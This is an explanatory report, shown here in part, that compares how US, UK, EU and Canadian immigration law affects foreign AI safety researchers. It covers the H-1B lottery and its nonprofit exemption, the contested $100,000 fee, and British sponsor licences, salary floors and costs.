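# Immigration law and where international AI safety researchers can work: the United States, United Kingdom, EU and Canada compared

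## Who moves for AI safety work and what immigration law decides

AI safety research is technical and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Researchers may, for example, test whether a chatbot can be tricked into explaining how to make a weapon, or draft rules for the companies that train such systems. The organisations that pay for this work recruit worldwide, but many of their offices are in a few places, especially the San Francisco Bay Area and London. A foreign researcher who takes a job there needs permission to live in the country and, separately, to work there. Immigration law sets the conditions for both, and as of December 2026 those conditions differ widely between the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Canada.

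MATS, a nonprofit that pairs newcomers to the field with mentors, plans around those terms. Most of its fellows work from Berkeley, California, according to its *Summer 2025* page, and London tends to attract people whose mentor is there or who would rather live in Britain. The listing for the next year's programme, *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, also gives London as the fallback for anyone who cannot get a US visa.

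### Where the jobs are

The companies that build frontier models (the most capable at a given time) employ safety teams. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Safety researchers also work at nonprofits such as METR, which tests whether new systems could cause a catastrophe, and in university groups. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists groups at Berkeley, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Charles University in Prague. Governments run institutes that test models. Britain opened the first in 2023, and the OECD names the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore among the countries that followed. Training programmes such as MATS spend a few months preparing people for jobs elsewhere in the field.

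Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the people working on AI safety. A contractor spent several weeks in spring 2026 mapping the field for MATS, and *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes some of the difficulties. Some people hold senior roles at several organisations, contractors don't appear on staff pages, and some groups also work on pandemics or climate change, so someone has to guess how much of each group to count. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate for the AI companies and concluded that their safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight.

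Job advertisements give a better idea of who is hiring. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analysed the AI safety and security jobs posted on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026, and sorted a little under half of them by type of employer.

| Employer | Postings | Largest single employer, where known | Share tagged as needing research skills |
|---|---|---|---|
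| AI companies | 645 | Anthropic, 253 | 37% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | – | 47% |
| Public bodies | 386 | UK AI Security Institute, 215 | 48% |
| Universities | 229 | – | 86% |

The other 1,954 postings came from organisations outside these groups, many of them small companies. The number of postings also doesn't match the number of hires, since one posting may cover several hires and many jobs never reach a public board. Still, the right-hand column matters for immigration because information security came up in 49% of the AI companies' postings, more often than research. A good security engineer may never have published anything, and would then get little use from a visa route that rewards a research record.

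*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 experts in AI safety and ethics, of whom 47% were in North America and 44% in Europe. The sample came mainly from attendees of one international conference, and 71% worked in academia, so it probably represents academics better than company staff.

Published papers are spread more widely. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* counts English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 by the country of the authors' institutions. The United States contributed to 21% of them, China to 12%, Germany to 5%, the United Kingdom and India to 4% each, and Canada to 3%. Germany's slight lead over the United Kingdom is hard to predict from the job market. Part of the reason must be that the count is broad. The American figure of 11,829 articles implies a world total of about 56,000, far more than the small field of dedicated organisations could have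 written.

Some people move because they can't find funding for safety work in their own country. A graduate student in Beijing or Bangalore can write a safety paper at home, but may find nobody there to fund the next one. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, China has no established career path in the field outside an underfunded doctoral track and a handful of positions, whereas San Francisco, Washington and London offer well-paid ones. AI researchers in general also seem to move on a large scale. In the survey sample for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 49% were of Asian origin but 18% lived in Asia.

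London has grown fastest in the past year, or at least most visibly. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that London would be its largest research hub outside San Francisco (MLex, 2026). By June, according to The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London* (2026), OpenAI had opened its first permanent UK office and Anthropic had taken space for 800 people, about four times its London headcount at the time. These offices are for staff of every kind, only some of whom will be safety researchers.

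The British government's AI Security Institute recruited from DeepMind and other leading laboratories, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports government backing of £360 million for the institute and about $10 million for its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American figure covers only 2026 and the British one has no stated period, so the true ratio is smaller than it looks, but the British institute is plainly larger. Mediafax's *Silicon Valley are un nou rival*, a Romanian summary of a *Nature* article, reports that ministers promote Britain to AI investors as more stable than the United States and more flexible in its regulation than the EU.

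The Bay Area is still an important location, since MATS sends most of its fellows there and Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco. People who want to influence American or European law generally need to be near Washington or Brussels. Canada has a smaller cluster that includes LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025.

### Enter, work, for whom, how long

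Getting a visa is easier to understand as four separate questions, because a person can get a yes to one and a no to the next.

**May this person enter?** Immigration law can prevent even a short visit. Partnership on AI's *Visa Laws, Policies and Practices* (2019) reports that Canada delayed or refused visas for more than half of the African invitees to Black in AI, a workshop at the major machine-learning conference NeurIPS, held in Montreal in 2018. Officials most often said that the applicant might not go home afterwards, or that the letters of recommendation were fraudulent, a conclusion they reached without asking the organisers. Most of these applicants had no plan to take a job in Canada. Even a visa does not guarantee entry to the United States. It allows the holder to travel to the border and ask for admission, and an officer there makes the final decision.

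**May they work?** Work authorisation is legal permission, from any source, to do paid work in a country. A visitor who may attend a conference and discuss a paper usually may not then spend three months on a local organisation's payroll. It is harder to decide what counts as work in research than in most occupations, because much research looks like study and researchers often receive a stipend or grant rather than a wage. The four jurisdictions define work differently.

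Immigration law can limit which employers a researcher may work for. Many work permits require sponsorship, meaning that an employer or programme formally backs the application and takes on legal duties. The result is often an employer-tied permit, which authorises work only for the sponsoring employer, so its holder cannot simply accept a better offer elsewhere. Someone who resigns over a company's safety practices, or whose small nonprofit runs out of money, may lose the right to stay as well as their salary. Other kinds of permission let the holder work for anyone or be self-employed.

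Immigration law also decides how long a researcher can stay. Most permission runs for a fixed term, and the holder must renew it, switch to another kind of permission or leave. Permanent residence, called a green card in the United States and settlement in the United Kingdom, is the right to live and work in a country indefinitely. Waiting time matters too, because permission that arrives after the start date may be useless. MATS applications closed on 7 June 2026 for a programme that began on 28 September, which left sixteen weeks to read the applications, choose the fellows and get the foreign ones into the country.

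### Employees, fellows, grantees, founders and students

The answers depend heavily on the applicant's legal position, which may have little to do with the research. Two people working on the same experiment in the same office can need quite different permission.

Employees have the simplest case because they have a contract, a salary that officials can compare with a threshold, and an employer that can sponsor them if it is willing to take on the cost and duties.

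Fellows fit less easily into visa categories, because a fellowship is a fixed-term research placement that pays a stipend and in law is often not employment. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, for example, offered three months in London, from 8 June to 28 August, on a stipend of £12,000. A work permit that requires an employment contract will not fit such a placement, and a student visa may not either, because most fellowships do not lead to a degree.

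This matters because fellowships are a main way into the field. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Organisations wanted recruits who needed almost no supervision, because senior people had so little time to supervise. They trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague who had that experience, more than interviews, credentials or even publications. So a person who cannot get permission for a three-month placement may also lose the job that would have followed. Remote participation is sometimes possible and avoids the host country's immigration system. MATS decides on it case by case, mostly according to the mentor's preference, and encourages people to come in person because so much of the benefit comes from daily contact with other researchers.

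An independent grantee has funding but no employer. According to the *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research groups, pays living stipends to some researchers. 80,000 Hours points to shared offices that can host independent researchers, LISA in London and FAR Labs in Berkeley, but a desk there does not by itself provide an employer who can sponsor a permit.

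Founders can have difficulty because the organisation that would sponsor them is their own. Officials may want proof that it is a real employer with money, and perhaps that someone other than the founder is in charge, when it may have only two people and a pending grant application.

Students come in through a university, which backs their application. They can usually stay for the length of the degree (four to six years for a doctorate, by 80,000 Hours' estimate), but with limits on paid work. The important question after graduation is whether the country lets them stay and look for a job.

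Many researchers pass through several of these categories within a few years. Someone might finish a doctorate, take a fellowship, live on a grant and then join a nonprofit, and each step could require new immigration permission.

### Who makes the rules

The United States has a single national system in which federal law decides who may come and work, and a state such as California cannot issue work visas. Several federal agencies share the job: one office rules on an employer's petition, a consulate abroad issues the visa, and border officers admit the traveller. The United Kingdom also has a single system, run by the Home Office, its interior ministry.

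Canada has a national immigration system, with Quebec as the one large exception. Under a 1991 agreement with the federal government, Quebec selects most of its own economic immigrants for permanent residence, and many temporary workers and students need the province's consent as well as federal approval. A researcher who joins LawZero in Montreal therefore has to follow provincial rules that don't apply to a colleague in Toronto.

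The EU is harder to describe because it has no single immigration system. Its own citizens can live and work in any of the 27 member states without a work permit, a right known as free movement. EU law calls people without that right third-country nationals. For them, the EU passes directives, which are laws that require each state to reach a common result through its own legislation. The directives on skilled workers and researchers set minimum rules on who qualifies and what rights they have. Member states decide much of the detail, including fees and (within limits) salary thresholds, and may keep separate national permits alongside the European ones. The EU's founding treaty also lets each state decide how many third-country nationals to admit from outside the Union to look for work.

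A researcher who wants to work in the EU applies to an individual country, such as France or the Netherlands. A French permit authorises work in France. Some EU rules make it easier to move to a second country later, but the permit does not give its holder a general right to work across the EU.

Denmark has a general opt-out from EU immigration law. Ireland may join individual measures, but has stayed out of most of those on work and research. Each runs its own scheme for third-country nationals, although both take full part in free movement for EU citizens. The United Kingdom left free movement at the end of 2020, and since then most EU citizens who want to start work there have needed permission. Irish citizens are exempt under an older agreement between Ireland and the UK.

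### Four test cases

Four invented researchers show how the same rules treat different people.

- **Asha** was born in India, has a doctorate in machine learning and five main-conference papers, and has an offer of a salaried post.
- **Bruno** is Brazilian, has a bachelor's degree from an unranked university and one workshop paper, and has an offer of a six-month stipend.
- **Clara** is a German software engineer with eight years' experience and no publications, and has an offer of a salaried post.
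- **Darya** is Iranian, is finishing a doctorate in Canada, and has an offer of a salaried post.

Free movement lets Clara start work in Paris, Prague, Dublin or Copenhagen without a permit or a review of her publications. Asha, Bruno and Darya are third-country nationals in all four cities, so they lack this right. In London or San Francisco, Clara needs work authorisation, as they do.

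## The American H-1B visa: lottery, fees and the exemption for research nonprofits

The H-1B is the main American work visa for graduates, and usually the first that a US employer considers for a foreign researcher or engineer. It is tied to the employer and, according to Mint's *H-1B visa FY2027* (2026), lasts three years, which the employer can extend by three more.

The job must be in a "specialty occupation". The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) repeats the legal definition: the work applies a body of highly specialised knowledge, and entry to the occupation requires at least a bachelor's degree in the specific field, or its equivalent. Machine-learning research and security engineering normally qualify. The test does not consider publications, which helps engineers.

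Most employers have to enter a lottery for a limited number of H-1B visas, but universities and some research nonprofits do not. That exemption probably matters more to AI safety organisations than anything else about the visa, including the six-figure fee that has kept it in the news since 2025.

### From registration to the first day of work

Congress allows 65,000 new H-1B workers each fiscal year, plus 20,000 who hold a master's degree or doctorate from an American university. The fiscal year begins on 1 October, so fiscal 2027 places are for jobs that start in October 2026 or later. An employer that had to compete for one of these places went through these steps.

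1. It registered the worker online between 4 and 19 March 2026, the dates in Greenberg Traurig's *USCIS Finalizes Wage Weighted H-1B Cap Selection Rule, Effective Feb. 27, 2026*. The registration gave the occupation, the place of work and the wage level.
2. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that rules on employers' petitions, made its selection by 31 March. Employers whose candidates it did not select could go no further.
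3. A selected employer had until 30 June to file a full petition. It first needed a certified form from the Department of Labor, in which it promised to pay at least the required wage. National Law Review's *H-1B FY2027 Cap Reached* (2026) adds that the petition now has to include evidence for the wage level claimed in March.
4. A worker abroad then went through consular processing, which means obtaining a visa at an embassy before travelling. Someone already in the United States, for example as a student, could usually change status without leaving.
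5. Work could begin on 1 October 2026 at the earliest, according to National Law Review's *USCIS Completes Fiscal Year 2027 H-1B Lottery* (2026).

USCIS announced on 17 July 2026 that it had enough petitions to fill all 85,000 places, so there was no second lottery that year. The next opportunity to register is in March 2027 (Mintz, 2026). A company that made an offer in April 2026 therefore cannot employ the candidate on an H-1B until October 2027, eighteen months after the offer. A large company may be able to hold the post open that long or employ the person in London in the meantime, but a nonprofit on a one-year grant usually can't.

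Employers can pay for premium processing, under which USCIS is supposed to act on a petition within 15 business days. This doesn't affect the lottery or shorten the wait for a visa interview. Financial Express's *H-1B registrations tumble 38% in FY27* mentions delays in getting interview appointments at US consulates in India, along with checks of applicants' social media.

### The odds at each wage level

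Until 2025 everyone in the lottery had the same chance. Under a rule in force since 27 February 2026, a higher salary offer can improve a person's chance. The Department of Labor publishes four wage levels for each occupation in each area, which correspond roughly to entry-level, qualified, experienced and fully competent workers. The number of times a person is entered in the draw ranges from one, for a salary that reaches only level I, to four, for a salary at level IV.

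The Department of Homeland Security published its forecast of the effect with its working. In an average recent year, employers registered 320,711 people and filed 94,900 petitions, so an equal draw gave each person a 29.6% chance. The department assumed that 28% of candidates were at level I, 55% at level II, 12% at level III and 5% at level IV. The average candidate then has

0.28 × 1 + 0.55 × 2 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.94 entries,

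which makes about 622,000 entries in all. Dividing 94,900 by that number gives a chance of about 15.3% for each entry, and the department multiplied this by the number of entries to get the chance at each level.

That forecast is now a poor guide. USCIS received only about 211,600 registrations in March 2026, 38.5% fewer than the year before. The multiplication also overstates the odds for people with the most entries, because once USCIS has drawn a person, that person's other entries no longer count. The department acknowledged this when it called its method an approximation. If each entry has a chance *q* of being drawn, someone with *w* entries has a chance of 1 − (1 − *q*)^*w*, which is less than *w* times *q*. The last column below applies this formula to the 2026 registrations, keeping the department's wage mix and its figure of 94,900 petitions, which gives a *q* of about 27.5%.

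| Wage level | Entries | Old equal lottery | Official forecast | Estimate for March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 29.6% | 15.3% | 28% |
| II | 2 | 29.6% | 30.6% | 47% |
| III | 3 | 29.6% | 45.9% | 62% |
| IV | 4 | 29.6% | 61.2% | 72% |

The estimate implies that about 17% of the people selected were at level I, close to the 17.7% that USCIS reported. The true odds of selection may have been somewhat higher at every level, because USCIS selects more people than it has places for, knowing that some employers will not file. It had not published an overall selection rate by July.

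In the new system's first year, candidates had a better chance of selection than its designers expected, and even level I candidates had about the same chance as all candidates had under the old system. The $100,000 fee on workers from abroad probably caused much of the fall in registrations. If the fee stays blocked, more employers may register in March 2027, and the chance of selection may fall.

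The table also combines two groups with different odds. USCIS first draws from all candidates, then holds a second draw for 20,000 extra places among the remaining candidates with American master's degrees or doctorates. Candidates with these degrees therefore have better odds than the table shows, and the others have worse. In 2026, people with these degrees made up 71.5% of those selected, up from 57% the year before.

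Because the wage levels are local, a salary that would reach level III in a cheap city might only reach level I in San Francisco. This favours the companies over small organisations competing with them in the same draw. If a job has several work locations, the employer must use the lowest level that applies at any of them, which could hurt someone who splits the week between the Bay Area and another city. When two employers register the same person, USCIS uses the lower of the two wage levels, so a second job offer doesn't improve the person's odds, and one from a low-paying start-up can reduce them.

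### Which employers are exempt

The law exempts universities, nonprofits affiliated with them, nonprofit research organisations and government research organisations from the annual cap. These employers do not need to enter the lottery and can petition at any time of year, for a start date that suits them. SHRM confirms that USCIS kept accepting exempt petitions after the 2026 places ran out.

The Department of Homeland Security relaxed the federal regulations that set the detailed tests for the exemption from 17 January 2025. A nonprofit research organisation must be tax-exempt and have basic or applied research as "a fundamental activity", which can now be one of several. Before the change, research had to be its main activity. The definition of research covers the social sciences and humanities as well as the natural sciences.

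An independent AI safety nonprofit can therefore qualify without any link to a university. METR seems to have a good case, since it mostly tests AI systems, and so does a policy institute whose staff write original studies. A group that mainly campaigns, gives grants or runs courses would have more trouble, even if it occasionally publishes reports. There is no public register of exempt employers. The organisation claims the exemption in its petition and supplies evidence such as its tax documents, publications and budget, and an official decides.

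Very new groups have an extra problem because many begin under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives their donations and employs their staff. The sponsor is the legal employer, so officials would ask whether research is a fundamental activity of the sponsor. A charity that only handles payroll and accounting for dozens of unrelated projects might not qualify for the exemption.

A nonprofit can also qualify for the exemption through affiliation with a university, which suits organisations that do little research of their own. It can qualify if a university owns, controls or operates it. More realistically, it can sign a formal written agreement with a university that establishes an active working relationship for research or education. It must also show that one of its fundamental activities contributes directly to the university's research or teaching. A nonprofit that supplies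 engineers to a Berkeley laboratory could probably meet this requirement, but occasional co-authorship with a professor would not be enough. A research centre that is legally part of a university needs no agreement, because the university is the employer.

A company doesn't qualify, even if all its work is safety research. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, but it is still a for-profit business and must use the lottery. A narrow exception covers company employees who will spend at least half their working time at a university or other exempt organisation, on duties that further its purposes. It might cover an engineer whom a company lends to a university project.

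For direct employees, the exemption depends on the employer, not on the employee's duties. A research nonprofit can use it for a security engineer or policy analyst as well as a scientist, provided the job is a specialty occupation.

The exemption has one serious drawback for the worker. Mondaq's *DHS Proposes Changes To H-1B Cap Registration Selection* (2025) explains that a company hiring someone away from an exempt employer must register them for the lottery like a new applicant. A researcher at METR who gets an offer from Anthropic in April faces the same eighteen-month wait as a candidate in Bangalore. Someone who has already won a place in the lottery can normally move between exempt and non-exempt employers during their six years on the visa. An exempt worker can partly avoid the problem by taking a second job at the company, which the regulations allow for as long as the exempt job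 continues.

Anyone setting up an AI safety organisation in the United States should therefore consider its legal form before its location. A nonprofit that does real research can sponsor researchers from abroad for H-1B visas at any time of year, while a start-up doing the same research has to enter them in the annual lottery.

### The $100,000 payment and the courts

On 19 September 2025 President Trump signed Proclamation 10973. From 21 September it restricted H-1B entry to people whose employers had paid $100,000 with the petition, according to the State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025). It applied to new petitions for workers abroad, not to foreign students who changed status inside the United States. The Secretary of Homeland Security could make exceptions for a person, a company or an industry, but there was no general exception for universities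 or research nonprofits.

Judges have disagreed about whether a president can do this. Immigration law lets the president restrict the entry of foreigners, and the government argued that this power extends to requiring payment. In December 2025 a federal district court in Washington, D.C. agreed, rejecting a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. Their appeal was still pending in the autumn of 2026.

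Twenty states, led by California, sued separately in Massachusetts and won. On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled that the payment was a tax, which only Congress can authorise, and that the agencies had also skipped the public consultation that federal law requires. Financial Express' *Can Trump reinstate the $100,000 H-1B fee* reports that he refused to limit the ruling to the states that had sued, so the ruling set the policy aside nationwide. He did not think a permanent injunction was necessary, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Vacates $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).

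The ruling was at first in effect for only a few days. The government appealed on 11 June, and the judge granted a temporary stay on 12 June, according to TechTarget's *U.S. court block of H-1B visa fee adds to uncertainty*. The stay allowed USCIS to keep collecting the fee until 24 July, when the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, declined to suspend the ruling any longer. Hindustan Times' *US court rejects Trump administration bid to revive $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (2026) reports that the appeals judges relied on a 1989 Supreme Court decision requiring Congress to clearly authorize such charges before the executive can impose them. The government had not explained why that standard should not apply.

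This timing was unlucky for employers in the 2026 lottery, because the $100,000 payment was in force for all but a few days of their petition window, which closed on 30 June. An organisation that had won a place for someone abroad but couldn't afford the payment had probably given up by the time the appeals court ruled.

On 18 September 2026, three days before the original measure was due to expire, the president signed Proclamation 11069, which extends it to 21 September 2027. *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) describes it as one of several new restrictions on businesses that hire skilled foreigners. Mondaq (2026) expected USCIS to resume collecting the fee immediately, on the argument that the Massachusetts ruling did not apply to the new proclamation.

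A second judge, Haywood Gilliam in northern California, prevented that on 30 September. He barred the agencies from enforcing the payment, including under the extension, until they go through public consultation. Health, education, religious and labour organisations had brought the case, *Global Nurse Force v. Trump*. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states.

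The Californian ruling protects employers on procedural grounds, so the government could answer it by holding a proper consultation. Consultation would not fix the defect Judge Sorokin found in the Massachusetts case, because an agency cannot give itself the power to tax. But that case concerned the 2025 policy, and if the Ninth Circuit suspended the Californian order, the government could try Mondaq's argument.

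By late October USCIS had begun to approve some petitions filed without the $100,000 payment, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee* (2026). Some had been pending longer than premium processing allows, and an immigration law firm had been preparing a lawsuit over the delays. On that evidence, employers do not have to make the $100,000 payment as of December 2026. They pay the ordinary government filing fees, which Greenberg Traurig puts at about $3,380 for most employers.

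Employers may still have to pay the fee, though. National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) reports a notice on the USCIS website that the government intends to collect the payment if the courts lift the block. It is unclear whether this would apply to petitions already approved. A cautious nonprofit that hires from abroad this winter might keep $100,000 in reserve, which would strain a small organisation almost as much as paying the fee.

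### The proposed $103,265 fee

A separate proposal from the Department of Homeland Security, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published on 25 August, would add a charge of $103,265 to all other fees for every petition that counts towards the annual limit. The public could comment until 24 September. The department had not issued a final rule by early October, and the fee is not in force.

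The proposal follows the consultation procedure that was missing in 2025, and it relies on the department's power to set fees instead of the president's power over entry. Its weak point is how the money would be spent. National Law Review's *DHS Proposes $103,265 Fee for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2026) lists immigration courts, consular visa processing and enforcement of labour standards among the costs the fee would help cover. Judge Sorokin had already said that USCIS may charge fees to cover the cost of handling applications but not to raise large general revenue. Opponents will surely quote him if the rule becomes final.

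Different employers would pay the two charges, because the $100,000 payment depends on where the worker is and the $103,265 fee depends on whether the employer is exempt from the lottery.

| New H-1B hire | $100,000 payment (blocked by courts) | $103,265 fee (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Company hires from abroad | Would apply | Would apply |
| Company hires a student already in the US | Would not apply | Would apply |
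| Exempt nonprofit hires from abroad | Would apply | Would not apply |
| Exempt nonprofit hires a student already in the US | Would not apply | Would not apply |

The student rows assume that USCIS approves a change of status inside the United States. If both charges came into force, a company hiring from abroad would owe $203,265 for one person, while an exempt nonprofit that recruits from American universities would owe neither charge.

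Very few employers paid the first charge while it was in force. Financial Express reports that the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration, counted about 85 employers that paid between September 2025 and February 2026. If each paid once, that is $8.5 million. Chowdhury (2026), in *Trump administration loses appeal over $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, also reports that court filings showed few payments by mid-February. Most new petitions arrive in the lottery season, which came after those months, so the final total must be higher. Even so, the count casts doubt on the government's estimate that the new fee would raise $8.8 billion a year. That estimate assumes employers will still file 85,000 petitions, the full annual limit, despite the fee.

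The payment would be a large share of a small organisation's payroll. A start-up with ten staff and an assumed average salary of $120,000 has a payroll of $1.2 million, so one payment of $100,000 is 8.3% of it, and $103,265 is 8.6%. At an average salary of $80,000 the shares are 12.5% and 12.9%, and at $200,000 they are about 5%. Two foreign hires in the same year would double these shares.

A ten-person research nonprofit would face only the $100,000 fee, and only for recruits from abroad. It could spread the cost over the visa's three years in its accounts, but it would have to pay the full amount upfront, and the new employee could leave after a month. Funders might reasonably ask whether the money would do more good paying most of another person's salary.

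### When the job ends

An H-1B worker who resigns or loses their job can stay in the country for a grace period of up to 60 days, or until their permission expires if that is sooner. Within that time, a new employer must file a petition for them, or they must apply for another status or leave. The grace period does not itself allow them to work, but if a new employer files in time, they can usually start there as soon as USCIS receives the petition. An employer that dismisses a worker early must offer to pay the reasonable cost of their journey home, but this does not apply if the worker resigns.

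Sixty days is a short time to find a research job, and the exemption limits where some people can look. Someone who came through the lottery can move to any employer willing to sponsor them, but someone who came through an exempt nonprofit can move only to another exempt employer, unless the lottery is open and they can find some other status until October. When a small safety nonprofit loses its funding, its foreign staff may therefore be unable to take jobs at AI companies that want to hire them.

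Visa Lawyer Blog reports that the Department of Homeland Security has proposed to abolish the 60-day grace period, which remains in force unless the department issues a final rule. Without it, a worker would generally need the next employer's petition on file before the last day of the old job. That may be possible for someone who plans a move, but it would be much harder after a sudden dismissal, and anyone who wanted to resign in protest would have to find a new sponsor first.

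### Results for Asha and Clara

Asha qualifies easily, since her doctorate is in the field of the job. If her offer comes from a university or a research nonprofit, she avoids the lottery and could start within a few months, depending on how soon she can get a visa interview. If it comes from a company, her chance in the lottery depends on her wage level. The estimate for 2026 is about 72% at level IV and 47% at level II, and her chance is higher if her doctorate is American. Her Indian birth doesn't affect the lottery, although it matters a great deal for the green-card queue. Her five papers don't improve her chance in the lottery, but they might support an O-1A, a visa for people with outstanding records that has no lottery.

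Clara's lack of publications doesn't count against her. With a degree in computer science she meets the standard, and a company that pays her a salary reflecting her eight years of experience would probably put her at wage level III or IV, with a 62% to 72% chance of selection in the lottery. If selected, she could start in October at the earliest. If she has no degree, officials would normally accept three years of skilled work in place of each year of university, so her eight years would count as less than three years of study, short of a four-year American degree. A research nonprofit could hire her without the lottery, but it could not waive the degree requirement.

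## Employer-sponsored work permits in the United Kingdom, the EU and Canada

In Britain, Canada and most of the EU, an employer can apply to bring in a skilled worker at any time of year, without a lottery. The main obstacle is usually the minimum salary that all three systems set. This can be a problem for AI safety nonprofits, which often pay less than the AI companies recruiting the same engineers.

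### The British sponsor licence

The main British work visa is the Skilled Worker visa. An employer needs a sponsor licence from the Home Office to hire anyone on it. The government's guide *UK visa sponsorship for employers* lists the application fee as £611 for charities and small employers and £1,682 for everyone else. An employer usually counts as small if it meets two of three tests: turnover of no more than £15 million, assets of no more than £7.5 million, and no more than 50 employees. A new nonprofit still waiting for charity registration will normally pay the lower fee because it is small.

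The nonprofit has to name a key contact, an authorising officer who is responsible for the licence, and at least one person to run its online sponsorship account. One employee can fill all three roles. The nonprofit applies online and then has five working days to send its documents, according to TopSource Worldwide, which sells employment services to companies that hire abroad. Officials may visit the office. Most decisions take less than eight weeks. For an extra £750, an employer may get a decision within ten working days, but the Home Office accepts only a small number of these requests each day.

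Once it has a licence, the employer can issue a certificate of sponsorship, an electronic record of the job and salary. The worker has three months to use it in a visa application, and the Home Office usually decides applications from abroad in about three weeks. A new charity should allow about three months between applying for its licence and the employee's first day. An employer that already has a licence may need only half that time, unless it has used up its allowance of certificates. Lewis Silkin's *Significant rises to sponsor licence priority service fees* (2025) reports that a request for more can take up to 18 weeks, or five working days if the employer pays a £350 fee.

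Sponsors must tell the Home Office if a worker leaves, stops turning up or changes role. Since 8 April 2026 they have also had to meet the salary requirement throughout the year. Mondaq's *Analysis Of Spring 2026 UK Immigration Rule Changes For Employers* says that someone on monthly pay must receive at least a quarter of the required annual salary in any three-month period. A charity waiting for a grant therefore can't ask a sponsored researcher to go unpaid for two months and receive the money later. The article calls the rule confusing and notes that the Home Office could use it to cancel an underpaid worker's permission.

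Since 1 October 2026, UK employers have had to check that some individual subcontractors, as well as employees, have permission to work, according to LegalVision's *UK Immigration Update 2026* (2026). Paying someone as a contractor therefore doesn't always avoid the check.

### British salary floors

A Skilled Worker visa requires a job in an occupation that the Home Office classes as graduate-level, apart from a few shortage jobs, but the applicant doesn't need a degree. The government's *Skilled Worker visa* guide sets the minimum salary at £41,700 a year or the "going rate" for the occupation, whichever is higher. The going rate is currently the national median salary for that occupation. The £41,700 floor doesn't fall for part-time work, so a charity can't sponsor someone for three days a week on £30,000. Applicants must also show upper-intermediate English. *A New Statement Of Changes*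 (Caldwell, 2025) reports that the Home Office raised the requirement to that level on 8 January 2026.

For eligible jobs, someone with a relevant doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics needs only 80% of the going rate, as long as the salary is at least £33,400, according to the same guide. If a charity offers £38,000 for an eligible job with a going rate of £45,000, an applicant without a doctorate would meet neither of the usual salary requirements, but one with a relevant doctorate would qualify because 80% of the going rate is £36,000. Recent graduates of British universities, people under 26 and some postdoctoral researchers need only 70% of the going rate, with the same £33,400 minimum, but can stay for no more than four years in total.

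The government plans to remove the doctorate discount in spring 2027. It announced this in the Budget of 28 October 2026, along with a cut in going rates from the median to the 25th percentile of pay in each occupation. VWV's *Budget 2026* (2026) adds that the general £41,700 threshold will rise in line with newer wage data. The researcher on £38,000 would then fall below the general threshold, unless they qualified for a planned discount for students, recent graduates and people in professional training. An engineer on £44,000 in the same occupation earns too little to qualify today but might qualify next year. None of these changes is in force, and the government has not published the new salary figures. A nonprofit that wants to hire someone with a doctorate on modest pay has a reason to apply this winter.

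### The cost of one five-year hire

Two other charges cost much more than the licence. The employer pays an immigration skills charge for each year of sponsorship, at £480 for charities and small employers and £1,320 for larger ones. The worker pays a health surcharge of £1,035 a year for access to the National Health Service, according to the government's *How much it costs* page. The visa fee below comes from Forsters' *Upcoming changes to Home Office fees from 8 April 2026* (2026), and the certificate fee from RBS Mentor's *How much does it cost to sponsor a Skilled Worker in 2026?* The Home Office issued another fee table for 8 October, so employers should check the visa fee before they budget.

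| Cost over five years, worker applying from abroad | Charity or small employer | Larger employer |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor licence (first hire only) | £611 | £1,682 |
| Certificate of sponsorship | £525 | £525 |
| Immigration skills charge | £2,400 | £6,600 |
| Visa application | £1,618 | £1,618 |
| Health surcharge | £5,175 | £5,175 |
| **Total** | **£10,329** | **£15,600** |
| Total if the job is exempt from the skills charge | £7,929 | £9,000 |

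A briefing on the immigration-law website EIN gives a similar total for a small employer, about £10,000. The employer must pay the first three items, and the law firm Withers warns that employers may not recover them from the worker through a loan or repayment clause. The worker is responsible for the other two, which total £6,793 and are due before travel. Most people finishing a doctorate don't have that much saved, so an employer that wants them to accept may need to cover it.

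The exemption in the last row depends on the occupation. The sponsorship guide lists "other researchers, unspecified discipline", social scientists, and research and development managers among the exempt occupations. Many technical and policy researchers at a safety organisation could come under one of these, but a software engineer in the same team would not. The employer has to choose the category that matches the person's actual duties. If the worker leaves early, the employer gets part of the skills charge back.

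### The fast-track licences and visas of 2026

In January 2026 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, promised fast-tracked sponsor licences for selected firms expanding in Britain. In February the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to refund visa fees and speed up visas for AI specialists, according to City AM's *AI minister promises UK visa fast-track for global talent*. An ordinary charity probably can't count on either, since the government chooses who benefits.

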